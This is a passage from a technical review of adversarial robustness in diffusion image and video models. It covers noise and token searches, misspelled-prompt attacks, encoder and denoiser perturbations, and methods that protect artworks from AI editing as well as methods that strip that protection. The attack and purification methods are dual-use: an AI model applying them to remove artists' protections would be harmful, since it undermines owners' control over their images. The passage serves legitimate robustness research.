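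Given a prompt such as "A photo of a cat", the noise search looks for a change $d_z$ to the starting noise $z_T$ that leaves the cat out of the picture. SAGE tries to lower the total probability that a group of image-recognition models assigns to the cat. It uses the signed gradient steps described earlier, each multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, for at most 500 iterations. No coordinate of $d_z$ may exceed 1 in size, which is a generous limit because each coordinate of the starting noise has a standard deviation of 1.

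Optimizing an objective of this kind can produce pictures that the recognition models misclassify but that still plainly show a cat. Liu and colleagues therefore added a classifier trained on images reduced to their edges, which makes it rely on shape more than texture. In an experiment with 40 repetitions, this raised the share of failures that people judged to be real from 32.5% to 77.5%.

The vanishing gradient needed a separate fix. During the search, SAGE adds a shortcut, or residual connection, from the perturbation to an intermediate latent:

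$$z_t^* = 0.9\,z_t + 0.1\,d_z, \qquad t=20$$

The gradient can now reach $d_z$ through the last 20 denoising steps, without passing back through the earlier ones. SAGE removes the shortcut before generating the final image, so the perturbation has to work from the starting noise alone. A direction that does harm at step 20 may not do harm at the start, but the success rates suggest that it often does. To check that the shortcut itself was not causing the failures, Liu and colleagues compared 256,000 image pairs and found that adding it changed the top predicted category in only 0.02% of them.

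They ran each search 512 times over 20 common object categories. They compared the searches with ordinary projected gradient descent through the sampler. In the table, a search counts as successful if human judges confirmed the failure it found.

| Model | Success, ordinary gradient attack | Success, SAGE | SAGE noise classed as non-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 12.5% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
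| DeepFloyd | 11.3% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE | not reported | 88.9% | 8.6% |

The last column is included because a sampler would never draw some kinds of noise, so an attack that relies on them is weak evidence about normal use. The measure combines a Shapiro–Wilk test with limits on the mean and variance. The ordinary attack produced non-Gaussian noise in 75.0% of its successes on Stable Diffusion, and SAGE does much better. The Shapiro–Wilk test alone, at its threshold of 0.05, would reject about one in twenty genuine random draws.

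However, passing these checks is weaker evidence than it looks, because they consider only which values the latent contains, not where they are. A random draw rearranged so that its high values form a circle would still pass. Liu and colleagues also found that harmful latents lie in connected regions, and concluded that random sampling can reach them with non-zero probability. That is true of any region with volume, but in a space with thousands of dimensions the probability may be far too small to matter.

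The random-sampling test is more convincing. It used 25,000 images generated from unaltered noise, covering five categories that SAGE had identified as fragile (umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp). The object was missing in 2.7% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% from version 1.5 and 50.5% from GLIDE. At least for these categories, users would encounter the failure without an attacker, although the search exaggerates it.

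Some of the harmful noise produced distorted pictures, and noise from the same regions also produced distorted pictures with other prompts. The rest produced natural-looking pictures that showed only a typical background, without the requested object. The paper lists step sizes, iteration limits and the position of the shortcut, but it doesn't give a guidance scale or compare scales.

The two kinds may well respond differently to guidance. If the prompt is intact and the object is missing, a stronger pull towards the prompt could bring it back. A distortion that appears whatever the prompt says probably shifts both predictions in similar ways, in which case changing $w$ would do little. Both are predictions from the one-step formula, and testing them would only require rerunning the stored noise at several scales. (The same sensitivity to starting noise is what makes it possible to improve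 images by choosing the noise well.)

### Adding a token that is not a word

SAGE's second search appends one artificial token to the prompt and does not adjust the noise. The token is a vector with no corresponding text. It starts at zero, and the search adjusts it with signed gradient steps, keeping every coordinate between −2.5 and 2.5. Liu and colleagues counted a success only if more than 80% of images generated from random noise were wrong, so one bad starting latent could not explain the result.

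By human judgement, the search succeeded in 87.5% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 84.2% on DeepFloyd and 88.0% on GLIDE. Randomly chosen embeddings never succeeded on the first two models. In one example, adding a token to "A photo of a cat" made the model generate a car every time. Measured by CLIP similarity, the altered prompt was still closer in meaning to the original (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). Some tokens had the same effect on many prompts.

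Guidance should make this attack stronger, since it multiplies the effect of a change to the prompt embedding by $w$. At a high scale, the sampler more closely follows the altered prompt, which leads to a car. Liu and colleagues did not report the scale for this attack either.

### Misspelled prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) searched for prompt errors that do the most damage while looking like ordinary human mistakes. They considered typos ("rde" for "red"), lookalike characters ("0n" for "on") and spellings that sound similar ("read" for "red").

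The attack needs only the finished images. It first deletes each word in turn to find which deletion changes the images most. Starting with the most important word, it tries five random misspellings and keeps the most harmful one. If the damage is still too small, it moves on to the next word. The best version of the attack measures damage by using a t-test to compare the CLIP scores of images from the original and altered prompts. Using a batch of images, typically 15, reduces the risk of mistaking normal variation between noise draws for an effect of the spelling.

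The table gives mean CLIP scores on Stable Diffusion, multiplied by 100, with the average number of character edits in brackets. Each row covers 100 prompts, and every score measures how well the images match the original, correctly spelled prompt.

| Source of prompts | Correct spelling | Typos | Lookalike characters | Similar sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 27.6 | 23.2 (2.9) | 23.1 (2.3) | 22.7 (5.4) |
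| DiffusionDB (user prompts) | 29.2 | 22.7 (2.3) | 22.7 (1.8) | 22.9 (5.0) |
| LAION-COCO (generated captions) | 27.5 | 21.7 (2.1) | 21.3 (1.9) | 21.8 (5.0) |
| SBU (photo captions) | 25.0 | 19.7 (3.0) | 19.0 (2.4) | 18.9 (5.9) |

Two or three edits were usually enough to lower the score by 4 to 6 points. This drop is substantial but hard to interpret without looking at the images, because clean user prompts already score about 4 points higher than clean photo captions. People who looked at the images judged the attack successful for 76% to 86% of prompts, excluding those where the altered prompt had given a clearly better match.

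These figures describe errors chosen to do harm. When Gao and colleagues misspelled important words at random, many of the prompts still gave correct images. An ordinary user's typos are closer to these random errors. *ProTIP* (2024) presents a method for verifying, with statistical guarantees, the probability that a model withstands random perturbations of a prompt. The distinction between average and worst-case damage also matters for guidance, because a higher scale could leave typical typos harmless but worsen the effects of the few that change the image.

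### When a small edit changes the request

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, attacked prompts by replacing or adding whole words, using a smooth approximation to word choice so that gradients could guide the search. The attack made the intended subject disappear or blend with something else for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, observed that the altered prompts often contain several objects and attributes, which Stable Diffusion handles badly even without an attack. Part of the success rate therefore reflects a general difficulty with complicated scenes.

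Changing a word can also change the prompt's meaning, so a different image may not be a mistake by the model. Gao and colleagues tried two standard word-level attacks from natural language processing and got "A red field on green grass" from "A red ball on green grass", which makes an image of a field correct. For this reason, they left word-level attacks out of their main experiments.

Changing single characters can cause the same problem. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustness in Both Domains* that an unrestricted two-character attack turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop", and the model drew what the new words described. They therefore banned edits that introduce new English words. The attack then had to use strings such as "!rizzly bear", which a person would still understand. Even with the ban, two character edits made SDXL, a later and larger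 version of Stable Diffusion, produce completely different images for two of the first five captions in a standard test set.

SAGE also searches for ordinary prompts that fail. It adds words that a language model predicts as natural continuations, and human judges check that the result is intelligible. According to the judges, the search found failing prompts in 59.8% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 52.1% on DeepFloyd. A prompt counted as failing if more than 10% of its images were wrong, a much lower threshold than for the artificial tokens. For instance, "A photo of a cat and fish" usually worked, but "A photo of a cat fighting fish" left out the cat in 97% of images, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 treats "fighting fish" as a kind of fish. Replacing "chasing" with "playing with" in a prompt about a cat and dogs reduced the failure rate from 66% to 29%.

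No single word in these prompts is wrong, so a spelling checker wouldn't help. A higher guidance scale $w$ may not help either, because it strengthens the prompt as the model has encoded it. If the encoding describes a fighting fish, raising $w$ should make the fish more convincing. Raising $w$ would be more useful when the text encoder has represented the request correctly but the denoiser follows it too weakly.

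### The text encoder's share of the damage

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage comes from the text encoder. Attacking the encoder alone has the advantage of requiring no image generation. Zhang and colleagues describe an early attack of this type by Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, which appends five characters to the prompt, chosen to make its CLIP embedding as different as possible from the original. This considerably changed the content of the images Stable Diffusion generated.

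Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked only the encoder, then trained it to resist. For each caption, their training procedure searches for a harmful character edit and adjusts the encoder so that the edited caption's embedding stays close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean caption. With the new encoder, SDXL's images matched the intended captions noticeably better when attacks changed one or more characters, and the rest of the model needed no retraining. This repair acts before guidance, so if the encoder gives nearly the same embedding for both captions, the guidance scale has little error to multiply.

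Comparing models suggests that the text encoder also affects how well a model handles wording. DeepFloyd uses a large language model, T5-XXL, as its text encoder, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a CLIP encoder. On the prompts SAGE found, confusion between nouns and verbs caused failures in 90.4% of images from Stable Diffusion but 26.5% from DeepFloyd. For prompts about particular actions, the rates were much closer, at 66.3% and 50.1%. The two systems differ in other ways, so the encoder may not explain the whole gap.

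Gao and colleagues found signs that the rest of the model contributes. They compared an attack that only moved the text embedding with one that tried to change the images while keeping the embedding close to the original. In one of their typo tests, image–text similarity fell by 0.21 points for each point of lost similarity between the texts under the first attack, and by 0.46 under the second. The distance an embedding moves is therefore a poor guide to the damage. In the formula $w\,J_e\eta$ from the previous section, the effect also depends on the direction of the change $\eta$. If the denoiser barely responds in that direction, even a large change has little effect at any ordinary guidance scale.

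### Text-to-video models

Experiments with video models support the same point more strongly. In *T2VAttack*, Li, Min and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from 2023 and 2024: ModelScope, CogVideoX, Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo. They adapted the five-character attack to each model's text encoder and compared it with two attacks that use the finished video to evaluate candidate prompts. One replaces up to three words with synonyms. The other tries 64 random words at the beginning of the prompt and keeps the most harmful one.

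The table shows how far each attack lowered the match between the video and the original prompt. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and the clean scores were between 79.8 and 83.0.

| Model | Encoder attack | Synonyms | One inserted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 3.3 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| CogVideoX | 2.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 |
| Open-Sora | 2.4 | 25.6 | 30.1 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.8 | 24.2 | 21.4 |

On ModelScope, the greedy version of the encoder attack shifted the embeddings by an average cosine distance of 0.23, compared with 0.21 for the inserted word, but the inserted word did more than seven times as much damage. Within each version of the encoder attack, the size of the shift had almost no rank correlation with the loss of quality.

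Li and colleagues also attacked motion, measured by how much the picture moves between frames. One inserted word lowered ModelScope's motion score from 45.2 to 3.4 and Open-Sora's from 67.9 to 5.5, leaving the videos almost still. HunyuanVideo's score fell only from 72.1 to 42.2. They attribute its resistance to inserted words to a component that rewrites the prompt before generation. Such components complicate any test of a complete system. For example, *MetaLogic* (2025) tested DALL-E 3 with logically equivalent prompts and had to begin each one with an instruction to use it exactly as written.

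The large drops somewhat overstate the effect of the attacks. Li and colleagues selected test prompts that scored highly on all four models, so almost any change was likely to lower the score somewhat. As a rough measure of this background effect, deleting the first word on ModelScope lowered the score by 2.4 points, and replacing it with a random word lowered it by 4.0. The insertion attack's effect on ModelScope also rose from 11.9 points with eight candidate words to 25.1 with 64, but some of that increase would appear even if the words were harmless, because the lowest of 64 variable scores tends to be lower than the lowest of eight. Regenerating the chosen prompt with fresh noise would show how much of the drop remains.

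Some of the edits also change the request. One replaced "panda" with "ailurus", the genus of the red panda, a different animal. Inserting "pomelo" before "a cat eating food out of a bowl" arguably asks for a pomelo, and Li and colleagues found that nouns were over-represented among the most harmful inserted words. Other edits barely change the request, but the model still fails. Changing "drinking" to "drink" in a prompt about a panda in a Paris café made CogVideoX leave out the panda.

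All the videos used 25 denoising steps. Li and colleagues used unattacked prompts on HunyuanVideo to check whether their measures depended on the generation settings. Changing the resolution or the number of steps had little effect, but short clips scored lower for motion. They did not include the guidance scale in that check or list it among the attack settings.

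## Perturbing the input image

A perturbed picture $x+\delta$ can disrupt the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ or the denoiser of a latent diffusion model used to edit it. The main attacks date from 2023 and differ in which part they target. Most of the experiments used early versions of Stable Diffusion, so their results are for those models and not for current image editors.

### Three attack objectives

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, developed two attacks under the name PhotoGuard. Their encoder attack makes the picture resemble a decoy from the encoder's point of view:

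$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{decoy}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the perturbation budget, and $z_{\text{decoy}}$ is the latent of another picture, such as a plain grey image. A person sees the original picture, but the model starts its edit from a latent that has moved towards $z_{\text{decoy}}$. The attack takes little compute because it never runs the denoiser.

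Their diffusion attack targets the finished edit instead:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta)-x_{\text{decoy}}\rVert^2$$

The function $f$ is the whole process, from encoding through every denoising step to decoding. Computing its gradient required more memory than a 40 GB graphics processor has, so Salman and colleagues computed it through only a few denoising steps.

The two attacks disrupt image editing in different ways. In one example, the user asks the model to turn a photograph of two men into a wedding scene. After the encoder attack, the men still wear wedding suits, but the picture has visible flaws. After the diffusion attack, the men no longer wear the suits, because the attack has also overridden the prompt.

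A third objective comes from AdvDM, an attack that Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Adversarial Example Does Good*. They wanted a picture that the model considers improbable. Diffusion models can't readily compute the probability of a picture, so AdvDM raises the denoiser's expected training error:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\rVert^2,\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

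Each iteration draws a new step $t$ and new noise $\varepsilon$, then moves every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that raises the error. Liang and colleagues used 40 iterations. The training loss is only an upper bound on the negative log-probability, so raising it doesn't necessarily make the image less probable, and the justification for AdvDM is mostly empirical.

Of the three attacks, only the diffusion attack can depend on the guidance scale $w$, because $f$ includes the guided sampler. A perturbation tuned to one scale might work less well at another.

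### Owners as attackers

All three attacks are meant as protective perturbations, which owners add to their photographs or paintings before publishing them.

Salman and colleagues tested PhotoGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255, 200 attack steps and $w=7.5$. For each picture, they found a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected version, then used the same seed on the protected one. The table compares 60 edits of protected pictures with edits of the unprotected originals. SSIM, the structural similarity index, is 1 for identical images.

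| Perturbation | FID from the unprotected edits | SSIM with the unprotected edits |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

The random-noise row is the right baseline. Salman and colleagues describe the edits made after adding random noise as almost identical to the unprotected ones, yet these edits have an FID of 82.6, partly because FID is unreliable for sets as small as 60 images. Both attacks clearly change the edits more than random noise does, but how much more is uncertain.

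Protecting a picture is harder than an ordinary attack because the owner has to perturb it before someone else chooses the model, prompt, edit strength and guidance scale. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that cropping, filtering or rotating the picture may disable the perturbation, and that it may not work on future models. Their remedy relies partly on policy. Developers would offer a service that protects pictures and would train later models to keep reacting to the old perturbations, which would work like a deliberately planted backdoor.

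AdvDM is mainly used against imitation of an artist's style. One imitation method, textual inversion, learns a new pseudo-word for what a few pictures have in common. The user can then put that word into any prompt. A protective perturbation has to spoil what the word represents, which also spoils the images generated with it from fresh noise.

Later papers found weaknesses in both approaches. Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection Against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, argued that raising the denoiser's error without a particular target is not effective enough. Their attack instead pulls the denoiser's output towards the latent of a decoy picture. Hong (2025), in *DIA The Adversarial Exposure of Deterministic Inversion in Diffusion Models*, pointed out that AdvDM and PhotoGuard are much less effective against editors based on inversion. These editors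 run a deterministic sampler backwards from the picture to find noise that would regenerate it, then use that instead of random noise.

### Encoder or denoiser?

Researchers soon disagreed about which part of the model these perturbations exploit. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, concluded that it was the denoiser. They chose one module $m$ at a time and searched for a perturbation that changed its output as much as possible:

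$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \lVert f^m(x,p)-f^m(x+\delta,p)\rVert_2$$

where $p$ is the prompt. The budget was 0.1, or about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They used 15 attack steps, an edit strength of 0.7 and $w=7.5$, with 100 pictures and five prompts for each. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with CLIP scores multiplied by 100.

| Module under attack | CLIP score with the prompt | SSIM with the clean edit | FID |
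|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.74 | 1.000 | 167.9 |
| None (random noise) | 34.18 | 0.198 | 179.0 |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 0.226 | 172.5 |
| Denoiser: ResNet blocks | 29.89 | 0.076 | 206.3 |
| Denoiser: self-attention | 32.37 | 0.108 | 206.2 |
| Denoiser: cross-attention | 34.48 | 0.250 | 171.3 |
| Denoiser: feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 0.096 | 190.1 |
| Layer before the decoder | 33.17 | 0.169 | 202.8 |

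Attacking the ResNet blocks, which are convolutional layers with shortcuts around them, gave the best results on CLIP and SSIM. Attacking cross-attention achieved almost nothing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the prompt dominates those layers, so changing the image has little effect on them.

However, the encoder attack by Zhang, Xu and colleagues did less damage than random noise by two of the three measures. PhotoGuard's encoder attack clearly beat random noise on the same model and at the same guidance scale, which suggests that the first attack was weak. It took 15 steps away from the original latent, while PhotoGuard's took 200 steps towards a decoy.

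Their edit strength also favoured the denoiser attacks. An encoder attack changes the latent before the sampler adds noise, and the noising formula then shrinks that change. On Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the change keeps about 77% of its size at an edit strength of 0.3 but 29% at 0.7. The changes made by denoiser attacks shrink too, but these attacks optimise them for their effect after noise is added, at the strength the editor will use.

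The CLIP score is also biased towards them, because an encoder attack doesn't change the prompt. The image of the two men in wedding suits would score well even if their faces were ruined.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found exceptions to their conclusion. For inpainting, where the model redraws only part of the picture, attacking the encoder lowered the CLIP score most, from 34.40 to 33.04, while the ResNet attack lowered it to 33.44. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, attacking the layer before the decoder produced the lowest score (27.61, compared with 27.98 for the ResNet blocks and 32.03 without an attack).

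The opposite conclusion comes from Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*. They gave three reasons for blaming the encoder:

- After an attack, the latent had changed by up to 10 times as much as the pixels, once both were on a common scale.
- Edits of a protected picture looked much like the result of simply encoding and decoding it, without running the denoiser.
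- When they perturbed the latent directly, with nearly 10 times the pixel budget, the denoiser's noise predictions still looked reasonable.

The last point is the most direct test of the denoiser, but looking at noise predictions is not a sensitive way to judge it. A noise prediction mostly describes the noise that the sampler added, so an error can be hard to see there and still damage the image once the sampler amplifies it. Comparing the finished images would have been more informative.

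Their quantitative results make a better case. By the chain rule, the gradient that AdvDM follows is

$$\nabla_x L = 2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;J_{\mathcal{E}}^\top\,J_\theta^\top\,(\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon)$$

where $J_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the derivative of the encoder and $J_\theta$ that of the denoiser. Xue and colleagues simply left out $J_\theta$, using an approximation called score distillation sampling. This cut the time per picture from about 65 to 30 seconds and halved the memory. They also reversed the objective, so that the attack lowered the denoiser's error. The table shows their results at the lowest of three edit strengths, with a budget of 16/255. Image similarity is the CLIP similarity between the edit and the original picture.

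| Attack | FID | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 0.956 |
| AdvDM (raises denoiser error) | 251.8 | 0.771 |
| The same without $J_\theta$ | 242.5 | 0.782 |
| Lowers denoiser error | 199.5 | 0.738 |
| The same without $J_\theta$ | 206.0 | 0.714 |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack | 342.5 | 0.652 |
| Mist (encoder attack plus AdvDM) | 346.7 | 0.648 |

Removing the denoiser's derivative makes almost no difference to AdvDM, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on finding directions in which the denoiser is sensitive. The damage also doesn't depend on making the denoiser's predictions worse, since perturbations that improve them also spoil the edit, usually by blurring it. Mist combines the encoder and denoiser losses but does hardly more damage than the encoder attack alone.

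These results concern low edit strengths, where much of the corrupted latent survives the noise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a strength of 0.7, which gives a denoiser attack more of an advantage. The two studies also measured different things. Every perturbation in both tables starts as a change to the pixels, so even an attack on the ResNet blocks passes through the encoder, and $J_{\mathcal{E}}$ appears in its gradient too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues showed which objective does the most damage in their setting, but a denoiser objective may succeed by finding a more harmful way to move the latent. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could record how far each attack moves the latent and compare latent changes of equal size.

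Which module an attack disrupts matters for guidance, because an encoder attack gives the conditional and unconditional predictions the same wrong input. This may leave little difference between them for the guidance scale $w$ to multiply. Neither study measured how the two predictions respond to an attack, and the module comparison used only one guidance scale.

### Removing the encoder

Pixel-space models are a natural test because they have no encoder to attack. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) used the AdvDM loss on three latent and three pixel-space models, applying it directly to noisy pixels for the pixel-space models. They then edited the perturbed images with SDEdit. The table shows how much each attack raised FID compared with editing the clean images.

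| Model | Type | FID, clean | Change at 4/255 | Change at 8/255 | Change at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent | 44 | +70 | +134 | +181 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent | 45 | +68 | +134 | +181 |
| DiT-256 | latent | 131 | +36 | +55 | +89 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixel | 109 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixel | 186 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixel | 85 | +2 | −3 | +1 |

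An attack with a budget of 4/255 degraded every latent model far more than an attack with a budget of 16/255 degraded any pixel-space model. The high clean scores of some pixel-space models don't explain this gap, because DiT-256, a latent model, also started high, at 131, and still rose to 220. The gap also appears in LPIPS, which at 8/255 rose by 0.38 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and by no more than 0.01 for the pixel-space models.

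The stage II result is weaker evidence than the others. This part of DeepFloyd enlarges a 64 × 64 picture to 256 × 256 and takes the small picture as an extra input. Xue and Chen perturbed only the large picture, so the model still received a clean copy of the scene.

They attribute the difference to the encoder, which enlarges the perturbation before noise is added. Without an encoder, the perturbation stays small relative to the noise, and the denoiser has learned to handle noise of many sizes. For example, at an edit strength of 0.3 on the DDPM schedule, a change of 8/255 in each colour value is about a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation.

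That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a perturbation is a coordinated pattern. A 256 × 256 colour picture has 196,608 values. If the perturbation uses its full budget at every one, it shifts the noisy picture by about 22 standard deviations in the direction of the pattern. Random noise would almost never do this, so a network could in principle detect the pattern easily. The denoiser's resistance must therefore come partly from training that has made it insensitive to some patterns, and an attacker might find one that still affects its output.

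### Were the attacks strong enough?

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. The results in Xue and Chen's table come from one loss, which other researchers had designed for latent models. They also tried PhotoGuard's full diffusion attack and the targeted attack from Zheng and colleagues on pixel-space models. Neither worked, but they show these results only as example images, without measurements. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, a later version of their paper, reports that adaptive attacks designed for pixel-space models also failed.

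Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024) replied with a paper called *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*. The denoisers they attacked are U-Nets, networks that compress the image through a series of blocks and then expand it again. The middle of a U-Net therefore holds a compressed description of the picture, somewhat like the output of an encoder. Their attack, AtkPDM, tries to change that description:

$$\max\ \mathcal{W}_2\big(U_{\text{mid}}(x_t),\,U_{\text{mid}}(x_t^{\text{adv}})\big)$$

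$U_{\text{mid}}$ gives the middle-block features for noisy versions of the clean and perturbed images. $\mathcal{W}_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If the features are treated as Gaussian, the square of this distance is the FID formula applied to features inside the denoiser.

Another loss keeps an image-recognition network's features for the perturbed image close to those for the original. An improved version of the attack makes the changes look more natural by adjusting the latent of an autoencoder and decoding it after each step. The autoencoder comes from Stable Diffusion, and the model under attack doesn't use it.

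Shih and colleagues tested three pixel-space models, trained on churches, cats and faces, with 30 pictures for each. AtkPDM corrupted SDEdit edits that started from $t=500$, even though only 28% of a perturbation's size remains at that step. Attacks based on the denoiser's training error distorted the input pictures more and the edits less than AtkPDM did, in agreement with Xue and Chen. AtkPDM's perturbations also worked on a fourth model that the attack had not used, and survived cropping and JPEG compression. Shih and colleagues also report attacking DeepFloyd IF in a poster on the same work.

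Pixel-space diffusion models are not immune, but it is unclear how much more robust they are than latent ones. AtkPDM limits how different the picture looks, not how much each pixel changes, so its budget has no equivalent in Xue and Chen's table. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their protected pictures don't look as good as those made for latent models. Running the middle-block attack at 8/255 and 16/255 on Xue and Chen's models would settle much of the disagreement. The main AtkPDM experiments used models without prompts, which have no guidance scale to vary.

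### A pixel-space model as a purifier

Xue and Chen used their finding to remove protective perturbations. Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture and denoises it, in the hope of removing the perturbation along with the noise. Their version, PDM-Pure, uses DeepFloyd IF. PDM-Pure makes 256 × 256 and 64 × 64 copies of a 512 × 512 picture, adds a little noise to the larger copy and denoises it with stage II of DeepFloyd IF under a general prompt. Stage III then enlarges the result, and PDM-Pure shrinks it to the original size.

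They protected pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255, purified them, and then edited them with SDEdit at a strength of 0.3. Edits of the unprotected pictures had an FID of 166. The table covers two of the eight protections they tested.

| Treatment before editing | FID, AdvDM | FID, PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 297 | 375 |
| Crop and resize | 210 | 295 |
| JPEG compression | 296 | 359 |
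| Adv-Clean (a filter) | 243 | 266 |
| Noise and denoise with a latent model | 300 | 385 |
| GrIDPure (pixel-space model, on patches) | 200 | 220 |
| PDM-Pure | 161 | below 220 |

PDM-Pure had the lowest FID for every protection, and for AdvDM it brought the score slightly below that of the unprotected pictures. GrIDPure, an earlier method, also uses a pixel-space model, but a weaker one. It cleans overlapping patches of the image using a small amount of noise, then averages them.

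As the row for the latent model shows, adding noise and denoising in latent space did not remove AdvDM's protection. Xue and Chen attribute this to the protections transferring well between latent models. A latent purifier encodes the perturbed image before adding any noise, so the latent is already corrupted. A pixel-space purifier adds noise directly to the perturbed pixels, while the perturbation is still small.

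This is bad for owners because an imitator needs only one good pixel-space model to clean a picture before giving it to any other model. However, FID doesn't show how well purification preserves individual pictures. PDM-Pure works at 256 × 256, which Xue and Chen acknowledge may lose information from larger pictures, but it can clean those in patches instead.

Simpler treatments sometimes work too. In the module study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, randomly resizing and padding the image raised the CLIP score after the ResNet attack from 29.89 to 33.84, close to the clean score of 34.74. JPEG compression and added Gaussian noise each raised it only to 30.75. The attack probably depended on exact pixel positions, which resizing changes.

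### Perturbations built to survive purification

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to build a protection that still works after purification, in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. They considered an imitator who purifies the pictures and then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on them. Getting a chosen perturbation through the purifier intact would be very difficult, because the random variation in the purifier's output is much larger than the difference between a clean and a perturbed picture. Their method, AntiPure, therefore attacks the purifier itself and aims for

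$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}\ \lVert \text{Pure}(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert_\infty$$

Before building it, they ran small experiments to find out why purifiers are hard to attack. One revisited the question of whether attacks work through the encoder or the denoiser. They perturbed Stable Diffusion's latents without going through the encoder, then fine-tuned the model on those latents. When decoded, the latents showed an unexpected change of style, which the fine-tuned model reproduced with little further damage, so the model had mostly learned what was in the latents. This result supports Xue and colleagues, and the test is better than inspecting noise predictions because it is based on finished images.

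Yang and colleagues also attacked the denoiser of a pixel-space purifier through its training error, and measured how much the features changed in each block. The features barely changed in the compressing blocks and the middle block. They changed substantially partway through the expanding blocks, but the difference had largely disappeared by the output. Yang and colleagues suggest that the U-Net's shortcuts reduce the difference by carrying less affected features directly from the early blocks to the late ones.

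This measurement may explain why AtkPDM succeeded where attacks on the training error failed. Those attacks barely change the middle block, while AtkPDM is designed to change it. If so, the denoiser has a weak point, but attacking the training error is a poor way to find it. The two experiments used different models and budgets, so this hypothesis still needs to be tested.

Purifiers are hard to attack for two other reasons. Their weights are fixed, so a perturbed image can't corrupt them as it can a model being fine-tuned on it. They also add only a moderate amount of noise, so they skip the noisiest steps, where a diffusion model determines an image's overall structure. The attacker can influence only the later steps, which mostly determine fine detail.

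AntiPure works within this limit by attacking the detail. One part of its loss alters high-frequency content, such as fine texture, in small patches of the predicted clean image. Another part makes the denoiser give similar outputs at different steps, so that it is less able to adapt to the amount of noise. According to Yang and colleagues, AntiPure distorted the final imitations more than earlier protections did when the imitator purified the pictures first, and its perturbations were the least noticeable. But they concede that they could not distort a picture's structure as attacks on fine-tuning do. An imitator would still get the right subject, with artefacts that make the imitation easier to recognise but don't prevent it.

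Their basic purifier doesn't use a prompt, so it has no guidance scale. PDM-Pure uses a prompt, so the imitator can also choose the guidance scale.

### Transformers and newer editors

Most of the denoisers in these experiments are U-Nets, whereas many newer image models use transformers. The only diffusion transformer in Xue and Chen's table is DiT-256, a latent model that generates images from class labels. At 8/255, its FID rose by 55, less than half as much as for Stable Diffusion, and its LPIPS rose by 0.19, compared with 0.31 and 0.38 for Stable Diffusion. These smaller increases may not mean that transformers are more robust, because DiT-256 was editing different pictures and had a much higher clean FID (131, against 44 and 45). A fair test would use the same encoder and pictures and change only the denoiser.

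The editor's design mattered even among early models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture according to an instruction. Perturbations made with Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser lowered the CLIP score by 3.55 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but by only 1.15 on InstructPix2Pix. Protecting a picture against one model may therefore not protect it against an editor with a different design.

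Editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext feed the encoded picture to a transformer as extra tokens. They still have an encoder, so an attacker can still try to move the picture's latent towards a decoy. They don't add noise to the input picture, so the perturbation would reach the network at full size, which should help the attacker. But the network receives the whole picture at every step and predicts a velocity instead of noise, so there is no particular reason to expect a perturbation tuned to Stable Diffusion's denoiser to work on it.

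## Prompt adherence against robustness when the input image is perturbed

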